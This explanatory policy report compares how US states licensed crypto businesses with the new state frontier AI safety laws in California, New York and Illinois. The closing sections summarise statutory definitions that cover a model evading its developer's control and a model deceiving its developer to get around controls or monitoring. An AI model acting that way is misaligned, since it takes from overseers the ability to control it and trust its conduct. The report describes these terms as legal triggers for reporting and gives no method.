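# What state-by-state cryptocurrency regulation predicts about fragmented AI governance

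## Why compare state crypto rules with state AI rules?

Cryptocurrencies are digital tokens that people own and trade over the internet, with ownership recorded on a shared public ledger instead of in a bank's books. For more than a decade, the US states, not Congress, set the main licensing rules for businesses that trade, store or issue these tokens. New York created a special license for them in 2015, the BitLicense. Most states also applied an older permit, the money transmitter license for firms that move customers' money, to some of these businesses. Congress passed no general law for the industry, and its first major statute on any part of it came in 2025.

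A similar sequence has begun in artificial intelligence. In September 2025, California enacted the first US law aimed at companies that train the most capable general AI models. New York soon passed a similar law, while federal policymakers argued over whether to override state laws. Both fields therefore have a patchwork, meaning that state rules on the same activity differ and there is no single national rule. Some officials already handle both subjects. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) runs the BitLicense and houses the state's new frontier AI office. In a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), President Trump directed the White House's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto to help draft a federal AI framework for Congress.

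The state AI laws are too new to have much of a record, and New York's does not take effect until January 2027. The state crypto rules have a long record that includes license applications, company departures and collapses, and eventually a federal response.

### State power, federal power and preemption

States hold a general power to govern, which courts call the police power, and may use it to protect health, safety and welfare. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution grants it, though its power over interstate commerce reaches most large businesses. Where valid federal and state laws collide, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority. Lawyers call this displacement of state law preemption. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes these forms:

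- **Express preemption:** Congress writes the displacement into the statute, as when the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 barred states from regulating airline prices, routes and services.
- **Conflict preemption:** a firm cannot obey both laws, or the state law obstructs a federal purpose. If federal law banned avocados with more than 7% oil and a state banned those with less than 8%, nobody could lawfully sell an avocado there.
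- **Field preemption:** federal regulation fills a subject so completely that states may not add even rules that agree with it, as with nuclear safety.

The boundaries are less clear than the list suggests. California once made new nuclear plants wait until a state agency found that there was adequate storage for their spent fuel, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in 1983 because the state's reasons were economic. The Court only sometimes applies its presumption that Congress did not mean to displace state law. The outcome also depends heavily on the wording of each statute.

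Preemption also requires a federal law. Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, found that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it preempted with a federal rule. They add that the Supreme Court requires a preempting statute to regulate private parties, not merely give orders to states. This requirement is looser than it sounds, since the airline statute met it by giving carriers a right to set their own fares. A moratorium differs from preemption because it pauses state authority for a limited time and need not set a national standard, as the Center for American Progress (2025) explains.

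When Congress sets a standard, it can choose a floor, which lets states add stricter rules, or a ceiling, which forbids them. ChangeLab Solutions, a public health law organization, cites the Clean Water Act as an example of a floor because it displaces weaker state pollution standards but allows tougher ones. Federal rules can also act as a ceiling. In 2000, for example, the Supreme Court blocked a state-law suit that faulted Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately left carmakers a choice of safety restraints. Air pollution law contains both kinds of standard. States may set stricter rules than the federal baseline in many areas, but in 1967 Congress overrode state emission limits for new cars and let only California seek a waiver.

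Buzbee (2007), in *Asymmetrical Regulation*, argues that a ceiling is a much larger step than a floor because it leaves the whole decision to one institution at one moment. If that institution is slow, badly informed or too close to industry, no one else can correct its mistake. Defenders of ceilings answer that a single settled rule lets manufacturers plan. Buzbee's argument is stronger for a technology that changes every few months, but it assumes that states would use the freedom a floor leaves them to set stricter rules, and use it well. The states' record on crypto can help test that assumption.

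Rules also differ in whether a firm needs approval before it can operate. A licensing regime such as the BitLicense requires a regulator's approval first, while a disclosure regime lets a firm operate without approval but requires it to publish or file information. The California and New York laws on frontier AI are disclosure regimes. *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2026) describes their central duty, which is that developers must publish the safety methods they choose and then follow them. If all fifty states required licenses, a firm would have to file fifty applications, and any state could keep it out by refusing. Fifty matching disclosure laws might require little more than sending the same document to every state. However, a licensing agency can refuse applications, inspect firms and revoke licenses, which gives it far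 more power than an agency that only receives reports.

### The businesses under regulation

A crypto exchange runs a marketplace where customers buy tokens with dollars and swap one token for another. Most exchanges also hold their customers' dollars and tokens, so a customer's balance is in practice a claim on the company. A stablecoin issuer sells tokens for a dollar each and promises to buy them back at the same price. It invests the dollars, mostly in short-term government debt, and keeps the interest. Both businesses carry risks long familiar in finance, since the company may lose, lend out or steal what it holds, or too many holders may want their money on the same day.

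A frontier developer trains the most capable general AI models. Its computers adjust a model's billions of internal numbers, sometimes for months, until the model predicts text and other data well. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and reason through problems, and sells access to the public and other businesses. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and the number of American firms building them at five to ten. California and New York apply their strictest duties to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. With AI, lawmakers worry less about missing money than about a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks,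 or that deceives the people in charge of it.

Crypto and AI pose a similar problem for a federal system, though they have little in common as businesses. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe the standard economic view that local rules suit markets that vary from place to place, while national rules suit markets with large economies of scale or networks that lose value when rules divide them. They give payments as an example of such a network and AI model development as an example of a market with large economies of scale. By that reasoning, both crypto payments and frontier AI are better suited to national rules than to local ones, but states moved first to regulate both.

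### Two claims about a patchwork

Critics say a patchwork of state laws burdens firms, drives them elsewhere and leaves gaps between regulators. The December 2025 order states that state-by-state regulation "by definition" creates 50 different regimes and makes compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. "By definition" is too strong, because legislatures can copy one another. Phillips-Robins and Singer found that New York took much of its text directly from California. The $500 million revenue threshold also exempts most start-ups from the heaviest duties in both states.

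Ball and Ramakrishnan note that burdens can grow even when two states adopt the same computing threshold, because the states may count computing power differently. One might include the computing power a developer used to generate artificial training data, or on a run that failed and had to restart, while the other might leave it out. The same model would then be covered by the law in one state but not the other.

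The legal scholar Kevin Frazier gave Congress a fuller version of the critics' case in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), which contrasts AI with pork. A pork producer can follow California's rules on raising pigs for only some of its animals, but an AI lab cannot afford 50 separate training runs. A rule that changes how the lab trains a model for one state therefore changes the model that everyone gets. Frazier concludes that states should regulate how people use AI within their borders and leave development to Congress.

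This is a serious argument against state rules on training, but a much weaker one against requiring labs to publish safety plans, which doesn't require a second training run. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the fear that firms will leave strict states. If a strict state's law applies to every model sold there, a lab gains little by moving its headquarters to a lenient state. Neither the order nor Frazier's testimony names a company that has left a state over its AI rules.

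Defenders of state action hold that states act when Congress does not, learn from one another and supply a model for national law. They like to quote Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann*, a 1932 U.S. Supreme Court case. Oklahoma had forbidden anyone to make or sell ice without a license, and its regulators could turn a newcomer away if existing plants already met local demand. The Court struck down that restriction. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann* quotes Brandeis's argument that a single state may serve as a laboratory and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". People who quote him tend to forget what the case was about. Liebmann's lawyers argued that the license existed to shield the plaintiff and a few other large companies from competition, which is a fair warning that state experiments can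 be used to protect established businesses.

*AI Regulation*, from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, applies the laboratory idea to AI, treating the patchwork of state laws as a testing ground for a later federal law. It warns that giving up state protections now, in the hope of a distant national agreement, would leave people with none, though it concedes that protection will vary from state to state in the meantime. *States on the AI Beat*, from the trade outlet PYMNTS, draws the parallel with crypto directly. It says that New York put consumer protection first while Wyoming tried to foster the industry, and that federal lawmakers could learn from such contrasts when they turn to AI.

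Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts nearly 100 AI measures across 38 states, but it is harder to establish whether states learn from such measures. Tyler and Gerken (2021) argue in *The Myth of the Laboratories of Democracy* that states lack money for experiments, can free-ride on their neighbors' efforts, and often have the wrong incentives. New York copied its AI law from a California statute that was only months old and had no results yet. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the governor probably preferred that statute because it looked less likely to provoke industry. This convergence may well lower costs, but it is not yet evidence that states are learning from experiments.

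The two sides also disagree on the factual question of whether a state's experiment affects only that state. Brandeis's defense of state experiments depends on this condition, and Frazier's central argument is that an experiment on AI training cannot meet it. A crypto exchange can stop serving one state's residents and keep operating elsewhere, so the condition has to be checked separately for each industry and each kind of rule.

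### Five tests

Both claims are loose enough to survive almost any anecdote. Broken into five questions, they make predictions that can fail.

| Question | What critics of a patchwork predict | What its defenders predict |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Costs climb with each added state, and small firms carry the most for their size | States copy or accept one another's rules, so one round of work satisfies many of them |
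| Who moves? | Firms leave strict states or stop serving customers there | Firms stay where the customers are |
| What do regulators learn? | States copy untested text or repeat old mistakes | States revise their rules in light of results |
| What harm do regulators catch? | Trouble settles in the gaps between agencies and surfaces after a collapse | A state stops something that federal agencies missed |
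| What does Congress do? | It has to clear the state rules away | It builds a national law out of them |

The answers may not all favor the same side. A license could cost a lot, push some firms out and still stop a fraud. Some of the evidence is also easy to misread. A company that says it is leaving a state may be bargaining, and a state that shut down a bad firm may have acted only a week before a federal agency would have.

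### What a precedent must share with a new case

A past case supports a prediction only if the causes of its outcome are also present in the new case. Fu and Phillips-Robins show how to check this in their account of genetically modified food. Vermont passed a labeling law in 2014, and less than a month after it took effect, President Obama signed a federal law that barred state labels and replaced them with a far weaker standard. Fu and Phillips-Robins attribute this result to three conditions: Vermont stood alone, experts widely thought its rule was mistaken, and about half the states had similar proposals pending, so the rule might well have spread. A strict AI law that no other state wants to copy would not meet the third condition, so Vermont's experience would be a poor guide to whether Congress would override it.

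In most of these cases Congress did act, so they show what came before federal action but not how often the same conditions arose and Congress did nothing. Crypto helps a little with this gap, because Congress left the states in charge for so long.

Each comparison between crypto and AI regulation depends on a different condition. Evidence about compliance costs applies only if the duties are similar, and a license application is not much like a published safety plan. Evidence about firms relocating applies only if an AI developer could escape a state's rule by moving or by refusing to serve that state. What state examiners found in crypto firms' accounts is useful for AI only to the extent that dangerous models leave evidence an examiner could understand. Lessons from sandboxes and other experiments apply only if the regulator receives information from the firms and has staff who can interpret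 it.

What Congress does depends on what the industry wants. When California alone limited car exhaust in the early 1960s, manufacturers called the state a special case and saw no need for a federal rule. They asked for national standards once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits. The crypto record can help predict a federal AI law to the extent that AI developers also come to fear several sets of state rules more than one federal set.

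## How did states regulate crypto businesses?

An exchange in Texas that wants to sell bitcoin to customers in every state and hold it for them first registers with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury, and sets up a program against money laundering. The bureau focuses on illicit finance, so it does not check whether the exchange could pay its customers back. Industry lawyers writing in Bloomberg Government's *Digital Asset Companies Struggle Under Patchwork State Licensing* (2026) observe that states fill this gap. Daniel, Sibbitt and colleagues (2025), in *State-Level Developments*, list Montana as the only state that requires neither a money transmitter license nor a special digital asset license for crypto companies.

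### Money transmitter licenses

States wrote their money transmitter laws for companies such as Western Union, which take cash from a customer in one place, pay it out in another, and owe the customer that money in the meantime. New York's law, as Mondaq quotes it, covers the business of "receiving money for transmission or transmitting the same." An exchange that takes a buyer's dollars and passes them to a seller can easily fall within this wording, whatever the legal status of bitcoin.

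It is harder to tell whether an exchange that moves only tokens needs a license, because that depends on whether the state treats tokens as money. South Dakota's Division of Banking announced in 2019 that it did, because cryptocurrencies were "monetary value" under its existing statute. Other states were less clear. According to the Bloomberg Government commentary, the same business may need a license in one state, arguably need one in another and need none in a third, so the count of 49 licensing states is slightly oversimplified. Firms pay for 50-state legal surveys and often launch a product in only some states.

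A licensed transmitter must keep a minimum net worth, buy a surety bond, hold safe investments against what it owes customers, and let examiners inspect its books. The amounts differ by state. The Money Transmission Modernization Act, a model statute that state regulators finished in 2021, for example, requires net worth of 3% of the first $100 million of a company's assets, 2% of the next $900 million and 0.5% of anything beyond, with a minimum of $100,000. An exchange with $300 million in assets would need $3 million plus $4 million, or $7 million. The bond is an insurer's promise to pay customers if the company cannot. Under the act, it starts at $100,000 in each state and rises with the money the company owes there, up to $500,000.

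As the exchange adds states, the same $7 million of company-wide net worth satisfies every state that uses the scale, but the exchange needs a separate bond in each. Forty states at the minimum would require $4 million in bonds. Investment rules can be harder to comply with than either requirement, because some states require reserves for all of a company's customers nationwide. The exchange then has to arrange its whole balance sheet around the strictest of those states, even if hardly any of its customers live there.

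### New York's BitLicense

New York wrote a separate rule for crypto after the collapse of Mt. Gox, a Tokyo exchange that lost an estimated $560 million of its customers' bitcoin. Benjamin Lawsky, who then headed the state's Department of Financial Services (DFS), hoped a clear legal framework would attract serious companies, according to *New York Set Its Sights on Being a Global Bitcoin Hub* (Reuters, in Fortune, 2016). The rule took effect in June 2015.

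The text of the regulation, New York State Department of Financial Services' *Virtual Currencies*, requires a license for five kinds of business:

- transmitting virtual currency for other people
- holding it for them
- buying and selling it as a customer business
- exchanging it for dollars or for other tokens
- issuing or controlling a virtual currency

Merchants who accept bitcoin for goods and people who buy it as an investment do not need a license. Writing and distributing software does not by itself count as a covered business.

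The rule applies to any of these activities "involving New York or a New York Resident", and it defines a resident as anyone who lives, is located, has a place of business or does business in the state. The Texas exchange needs a BitLicense to serve even one customer in Buffalo, even if it has no office or employees in New York.

An applicant files under oath and pays $5,000, which DFS keeps even if it refuses the application. The application must describe the company's past, present and proposed business, its banking arrangements and all its compliance policies, and include proof that the company has met its New York tax obligations. An independent agency must investigate the senior officers and everyone who owns 10% or more of the stock. These people must also submit fingerprints, as must every employee with access to customer funds. Lawyers told Reuters that an application could run to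 500 pages.

DFS has 90 days to decide on an application, but the period starts only when the superintendent, who heads the agency, considers the application complete. The superintendent can also extend the period, so the deadline does little to speed up decisions. Approval is also a matter of judgment, because DFS has to believe that the applicant will do business "honestly, fairly, equitably, carefully, and efficiently".

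Under the BitLicense, the superintendent also decides how much capital each company must hold, whereas the model act uses a formula. The superintendent weighs factors such as the company's borrowing, the volatility of its assets and the protection its customers already have. DFS can therefore require more capital from a risky exchange than from a cautious custodian, but an applicant cannot work out the amount in advance.

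The custody rule is much firmer. An exchange whose customers have deposited 1,000 bitcoin must hold 1,000 bitcoin, and it may not lend them out or pledge them as security for its own debts. A licensee must also get written approval from DFS before it introduces a materially new product or lets anyone take control of the company. Many licenses require approval only once, but a BitLicense holder needs it again for each materially new product. A comparable rule for AI would require a developer to get DFS's approval before each major model release.

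The anti-money-laundering duties add to the federal ones. The exchange must check its customers' identities, compare their names with the federal sanctions list and watch for suspicious transactions. If one person swaps more than $10,000 of one token for another in a day, and federal law does not already require a report, the exchange must notify DFS within 24 hours. It also needs a cybersecurity program that can identify risks, protect systems, detect intrusions, respond to them and restore service. The program must follow a written policy that the exchange's board approves every year.

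DFS must examine each licensee at least once every two calendar years. Between examinations, it receives quarterly accounts and an audited annual statement. Its examiners can also look at affiliated companies and at business outside New York that could affect the licensed business. For a national exchange, this can cover most of the company, so a New York examination may also protect customers in states that have never examined it.

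An exchange that handles dollars may need New York's money transmitter license as well. Bittrex, a Washington State exchange, applied for both licenses. In April 2019, DFS took the unusual step of announcing that it had refused them.

A company can also ask DFS for a limited purpose trust charter under New York's banking law. If the superintendent approves its crypto business, the company needs no BitLicense. A trust company can act as a fiduciary, legally bound to put its clients' interests first, which a BitLicense alone does not allow. It generally cannot take deposits or make loans, according to Orrick's *NYDFS grants limited purpose trust charter to fintech subsidiary* (2026). Some corporate groups hold both a charter and a BitLicense. In July 2026, DFS granted a charter to a subsidiary of a stablecoin issuer that had held a BitLicense since 2015.

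### How quickly New York approved companies

Under the transitional rule in Justia's *Section 200.21*, firms already in business in New York in 2015 had 45 days to apply for a BitLicense and could keep operating until DFS refused them. Newcomers had to wait for a license, and DFS issued very few at first. At the end of October 2016, sixteen months after the rule took effect, DFS had granted two of 25 applications (8%) and refused four. Another four had been withdrawn, and 15 were pending. Two more companies had received trust charters. Washington State had licensed seven crypto companies since 2013 under its ordinary money transmitter law.

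Staff turnover added to the delay caused by the rule's design. Lawsky left DFS just after the rule came into force, several senior staff who knew the BitLicense soon followed, and a new superintendent did not take over until June 2016. A state that builds its own specialist regime depends on a few specialists. New York's new frontier AI office, in the same department, could face the same problem.

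Approvals remained slow after the vacancy ended. *BitLicense Recipients* (2020), a running list, dates Coinbase's license to January 2017 and the next one to November of that year. By May 2026 the total had reached about 40, an average of fewer than four a year, according to The Block's *Mastercard secures New York State BitLicense* (2026). DFS granted three of those licenses in 2026 and has since approved others, including one for the trading firm B2C2 (Jones, 2026, *B2C2 secures New York BitLicense for institutional crypto trading*).

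DFS did try to make entry easier. The regulation allows a conditional license, normally for two years, for a company that does not yet meet every requirement. In 2020 the department began letting newcomers enter by partnering with an established licensee. Chambers' *Blockchain & Crypto-Assets 2026* (2026) gives PayPal's arrangement with Paxos as the standard example. Even a full license does not guarantee a quick launch. The trading platform eToro received one in 2023 but did not launch crypto trading in the state until 2026.

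DFS's long reviews were not always thorough, according to auditors from the office of New York's comptroller, the state's chief fiscal officer. They reported missing fingerprints, missing tax and financial information, and long gaps between DFS's risk assessment of an applicant and its approval, according to CoinDesk's *New York's Crypto BitLicense Oversight Criticized by State's Comptroller* (2024). DFS replied that the problems predated its current leadership and that it had dealt with them, but the auditors maintained that several remained. The dispute matters for any regime that relies on approval in advance, because requiring a 500-page file does not ensure that the agency has the staff to check it.

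Some New York politicians want stricter rules. In January 2026, State Senator Zellnor Myrie proposed making it a crime to run a crypto business without the license, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed NY Legislation May Mean Potential Criminal Charges for Unlicensed Crypto Firms* (2026).

### California's later version

California's lawmakers had withdrawn two crypto bills by 2016, and they did not pass the Digital Financial Assets Law until 2023. The law requires a license for exchanges, firms that hold tokens for customers, and operators of kiosks that sell tokens for cash. Like the BitLicense, it applies to out-of-state companies that serve the state's residents. It sets capital and disclosure requirements, and an exchange must certify the tokens it lists.

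The legislature later moved the licensing deadline from July 2025 to July 2026, and the state needed nearly all of the extra year. Companies could apply from March 9, 2026, according to Jones Day's *Registration Under California Digital Financial Assets Law Begins March 9* (2026). The detailed rules were still unfinished then, and in May the office that reviews state regulations rejected them on technical grounds. The office approved a revised version on June 29, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill amending the law on June 30, and licensing began on July 1. Morrison Foerster's *California Digital Assets and Fintech Update* (2026) sets out this sequence and the final terms.

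A company that had filed a complete application by July 1 can keep serving Californians while the Department of Financial Protection and Innovation decides, but all others must wait for a license. The Texas exchange doesn't need a separate California money transmitter license if it handles dollars only to pay for its customers' tokens or to pay them the proceeds of a sale.

California's regulator may grant a conditional license to a company that already holds a New York BitLicense or a New York trust charter that covers crypto. This is the clearest example of reciprocity between the two states. The New York approval originally had to date from January 1, 2023 or earlier. The June 2026 amendment moved the cutoff to January 1, 2025, so MoonPay, a payments company that received its BitLicense in June 2025, would still not qualify. New York has no equivalent shortcut, but its superintendent may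 consider an applicant's other licenses when deciding whether to grant a conditional one.

The June amendment also repealed the chapter on stablecoins, because Congress had passed a federal stablecoin law in 2025. The state's stablecoin rules never took effect, though officials had spent years preparing for the law. The rest of the law remains in force. In November 2026 the department ordered the kiosk operator CoinFlip to pay more than $4.8 million to scam victims, as YubaNet's *California Recovers Over $4.8 Million for Scam Victims* (2026) reports.

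### Wyoming's bank charter

In 2019, Wyoming's legislature instead created the special purpose depository institution, a state bank meant for companies, including crypto businesses, that struggled to open ordinary bank accounts. Such a bank can take deposits and hold digital assets for customers. It must keep liquid assets worth at least 100% of its deposits and may not lend those deposits out. Because it does not make the loans that usually cause banks to fail, Wyoming does not require it to have federal deposit insurance. The exchange Kraken received the first such charter in September 2020.

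Wyoming's charter puts banking and crypto custody under one state supervisor, which could save the Texas exchange from needing several permits. It helps much less in other states, which Wyoming cannot force to honor the charter. New York's BitLicense exemption covers companies chartered under New York's own banking law, so by the regulation's wording, a Wyoming bank with customers in Buffalo is not exempt. The model money transmitter act exempts banks with federal deposit insurance, which a Wyoming bank may not have.

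### Attempts to make the rules uniform

The Uniform Law Commission, a body of lawyers appointed by the states to draft model statutes, finished a uniform act for virtual currency businesses in 2017. The act would exempt firms with less than $5,000 a year in covered activity, let those with up to $35,000 register without a full license, and require a license for larger firms. Few states adopted it. Louisiana based a 2020 law on it, and California borrowed parts of it, including the idea that a company "controls" a token if it can carry out a transaction alone or block one indefinitely.

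Many more states have adopted the Money Transmission Modernization Act. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state financial regulators, wrote it with help from industry. Twenty-three states had adopted some version by August 2024, according to Cooley's *US States Adopt Model Money Transmission Act, but Harmonization Remains Elusive* (2024), and 31 had by November 2026, according to CSBS's *Money Transmission Modernization Act (MTMA)* (2026).

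CSBS adds that companies licensed in at least one adopting state handle 99% of reported money transmission. That figure includes all of each company's reported business, so it doesn't show that the adopting states' rules cover nearly all money transmission. For a company licensed in Arizona and New York, for example, it includes business done under New York's quite different rules.

Many of the 31 states adopted only parts of the act. The examples below come from CSBS's *2022-2026 Money Transmission Modernization Act Proposed and Enacted Legislation* (2026) and from Daniel and colleagues.

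| State | What it did with the model act |
|---|---|
| Texas | Adopted it, added dollar-backed stablecoins to the definition of money, and separately required exchanges to file yearly proof of reserves |
| Vermont | Adopted it with the optional crypto provisions, then rewrote those: no unlicensed custodians, and a daily limit of $1,000 in cash per customer at kiosks |
| South Dakota | Left out the crypto provisions, but requires licensees to hold the same tokens they owe |
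| Minnesota | Adopted it with the crypto provisions in 2023, then exempted payroll providers in 2024 |
| California | Took its rules on net worth, exemptions and some investments, and wrote a separate crypto law |
| Utah | Took its approach to who controls a company |

New York, Florida and Pennsylvania do not appear on the CSBS list at all.

States have found it easier to share the work of licensing and examining companies than to agree on common laws. The Texas exchange can file many of its applications through the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System, a website with standard forms for companies and their officers. In 2018 seven states agreed that one of them could review the core of an application, such as the business plan and background checks, and that the others would accept its findings. In 2020 state regulators announced a program of single joint examinations for the largest payments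 companies. Some states, including South Dakota and West Virginia, added provisions to their laws on multistate examinations and on accepting other states' reports.

These arrangements cut repetition without changing what each state requires. California, for instance, takes applications through the common system and uses its standard forms, but adds its own form on the personal finances of officers and directors. The exchange can apply to many regulators through the system, but each one still decides whether to grant a license.

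### Why the rules stayed different

CSBS can recommend a model act, but each legislature has to pass it, and every vote gives interest groups a chance to change it. The act can cover payroll companies because they move employers' money to employees, but these companies won exemptions in several states. Nevada exempted payroll processing. Nebraska exempted only processors that had fewer than 20 employees or served fewer than 50 employees living in the state, and only if their managers met certain conditions. Michigan legislators introduced two versions of the act in the same session, one that covered payroll processors and one that exempted them.

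Crypto was an especially weak point in the act because CSBS had made the crypto provisions optional. That probably helped the rest of the act pass, since a legislature could modernize its money transmitter law without taking a position on bitcoin. But it also left states free to set different rules for the newest part of the industry, where companies most needed common ones.

New York and California had less reason to join because each had built its own system. In its reply to the auditors, DFS called itself "the premier regulator of virtual currencies in the nation", and an agency with that view of itself is unlikely to swap its rules for a compromise among 50 states. Both states are also too large for most national companies to ignore, so neither had to harmonize its rules to keep the industry. Their rules differ as a result. New York presumes that an investor with 10% of the voting stock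 controls a company, while California's threshold is 25%. Someone buying 15% of the Texas exchange would normally need approval from New York, but California would not treat the stake alone as control.

Some of the variation between states protects customers. Suppose an exchange owes its customers 100 bitcoin and holds dollars of equal value. If bitcoin's price doubles, the dollars cover only half the debt. South Dakota prevents this by requiring licensees to hold the same tokens they owe. Vermont goes further by refusing to count a "wrapped" token, a stand-in issued on a different blockchain, as backing for the original. Such rules do complicate the work of company treasurers, as described in a Bloomberg Government article, but a national standard without them would have been simpler at the expense of customers' safety.

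States that adopted the same wording did not always apply it the same way. CSBS concedes that "uneven adoption and interpretation" have led examiners in the field and their supervisors to apply the act differently, and it now runs a process for requesting common guidance. It has had to address, for example, how to treat stablecoins when calculating a company's tangible net worth, since the same exchange could meet the requirement in one state and fail it in another. California and New York could likewise apply their frontier AI laws differently, however similar the wording. The states needed a standing body to manage that risk for money transmitters, and it is still issuing guidance after five years of adoptions.

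## What do state laws require of frontier AI developers?

By July 2026, three states had enacted safety laws for companies that train the most capable general AI models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect in January 2027. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet.

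Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether these laws form a common standard or a patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds "the same core regulatory template" in all three, and DLA Piper (2026) sees an "emerging de facto national standard". Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois act as adding to "an emerging patchwork". The laws are short and similar enough to compare clause by clause.

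### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as "a stricter version" of SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later. For example, SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which SB 53 does not require.

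Between the two bills, an expert group that Newsom had asked for advice published a report that strongly emphasized transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that this emphasis encouraged State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, to rebuild SB 53 around the report in the summer of 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also traces key elements of the law to the report.

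The bill changed again before it passed. An earlier draft included annual audits by independent third parties, according to a summary on LegiPlex, a bill-tracking site. The Assembly amended the bill on September 5, according to the California Legislature's analysis, and the version Newsom signed on September 29 had no audit requirement. Developers only have to describe how they approach using third parties to assess risks. Without the shutdown duty and the audits, the law mostly requires developers to describe their safety work publicly and then do what they described.

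### Which developers and which dangers

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI policy documents, includes the definitions that determine who has duties under the law. The threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material changes, and a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins such a run. The $500 million revenue test for "large" developers combines the revenue of a company and its affiliates over the previous calendar year.

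The law is concerned with catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human supervision
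- evade the control of its developer or user

These thresholds are high. If the worst foreseeable cyberattack by a model would do $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, the law would not treat it as a catastrophic risk. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

The other two laws, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeat these definitions almost word for word. The table compares the main duties.

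| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Large developers, on ten topics | Same ten topics, "in detail" | Same ten topics |
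| Transparency report | With each new or substantially modified model | Same | Same, with risk summaries in machine-readable form |
| Deadline to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Statement to file before operating | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Fee | None | Share of the state's costs | Share of the state's costs |
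| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the act | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office within DFS | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General; DFS office for missing filings and fees | Attorney General; emergency management agency for missing filings and fees |

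### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer has to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Suppose a lab decides that a model needs extra safeguards once it can help a biology student make a dangerous virus. The framework must describe that threshold, how the lab tests for it, which safeguards it triggers and how the lab reviews them before release. It must also cover cybersecurity, incident response, internal governance and the risks of models the lab uses only internally.

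None of the three laws sets the threshold or chooses the safeguards. The state can penalize a lab for breaking its own framework, so a lab that makes precise promises takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague ones. New York's wording may limit this problem a little, because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic, while California and Illinois require only a description of how it "approaches" them.

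Developers can also change their frameworks, but must publish any material change and a justification for it within 30 days. A developer could therefore apparently loosen a threshold, release a model under the looser rule and publish the change afterwards.

The transparency report accompanies each new or substantially modified model. Every frontier developer must give seven basic facts, such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A model card, the technical description that labs commonly publish with a new model, is enough if it contains this information. California's legislature found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, so for them the law made an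 existing practice compulsory and somewhat more uniform.

Labs also use models internally before releasing them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) points out that these models are often more advanced than the public ones and sometimes have fewer safeguards. All three laws therefore require large developers to send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule, while New York and Illinois require the agency to agree to it.

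Smaller frontier developers must publish the basic facts, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the main penalty clause in each law applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law but face none of these fines. Even a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent.

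### What counts as an incident

All three laws define a critical safety incident as any of these events:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without authorization, or changes or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or suffers an injury.
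- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Behavior that a developer deliberately provoked in a test does not count.

Except under the clause on deception, a developer has to report an incident only after it has caused harm. If someone stole the weights of a developer's most dangerous model but had not yet hurt anyone, the developer would not have to report the theft.

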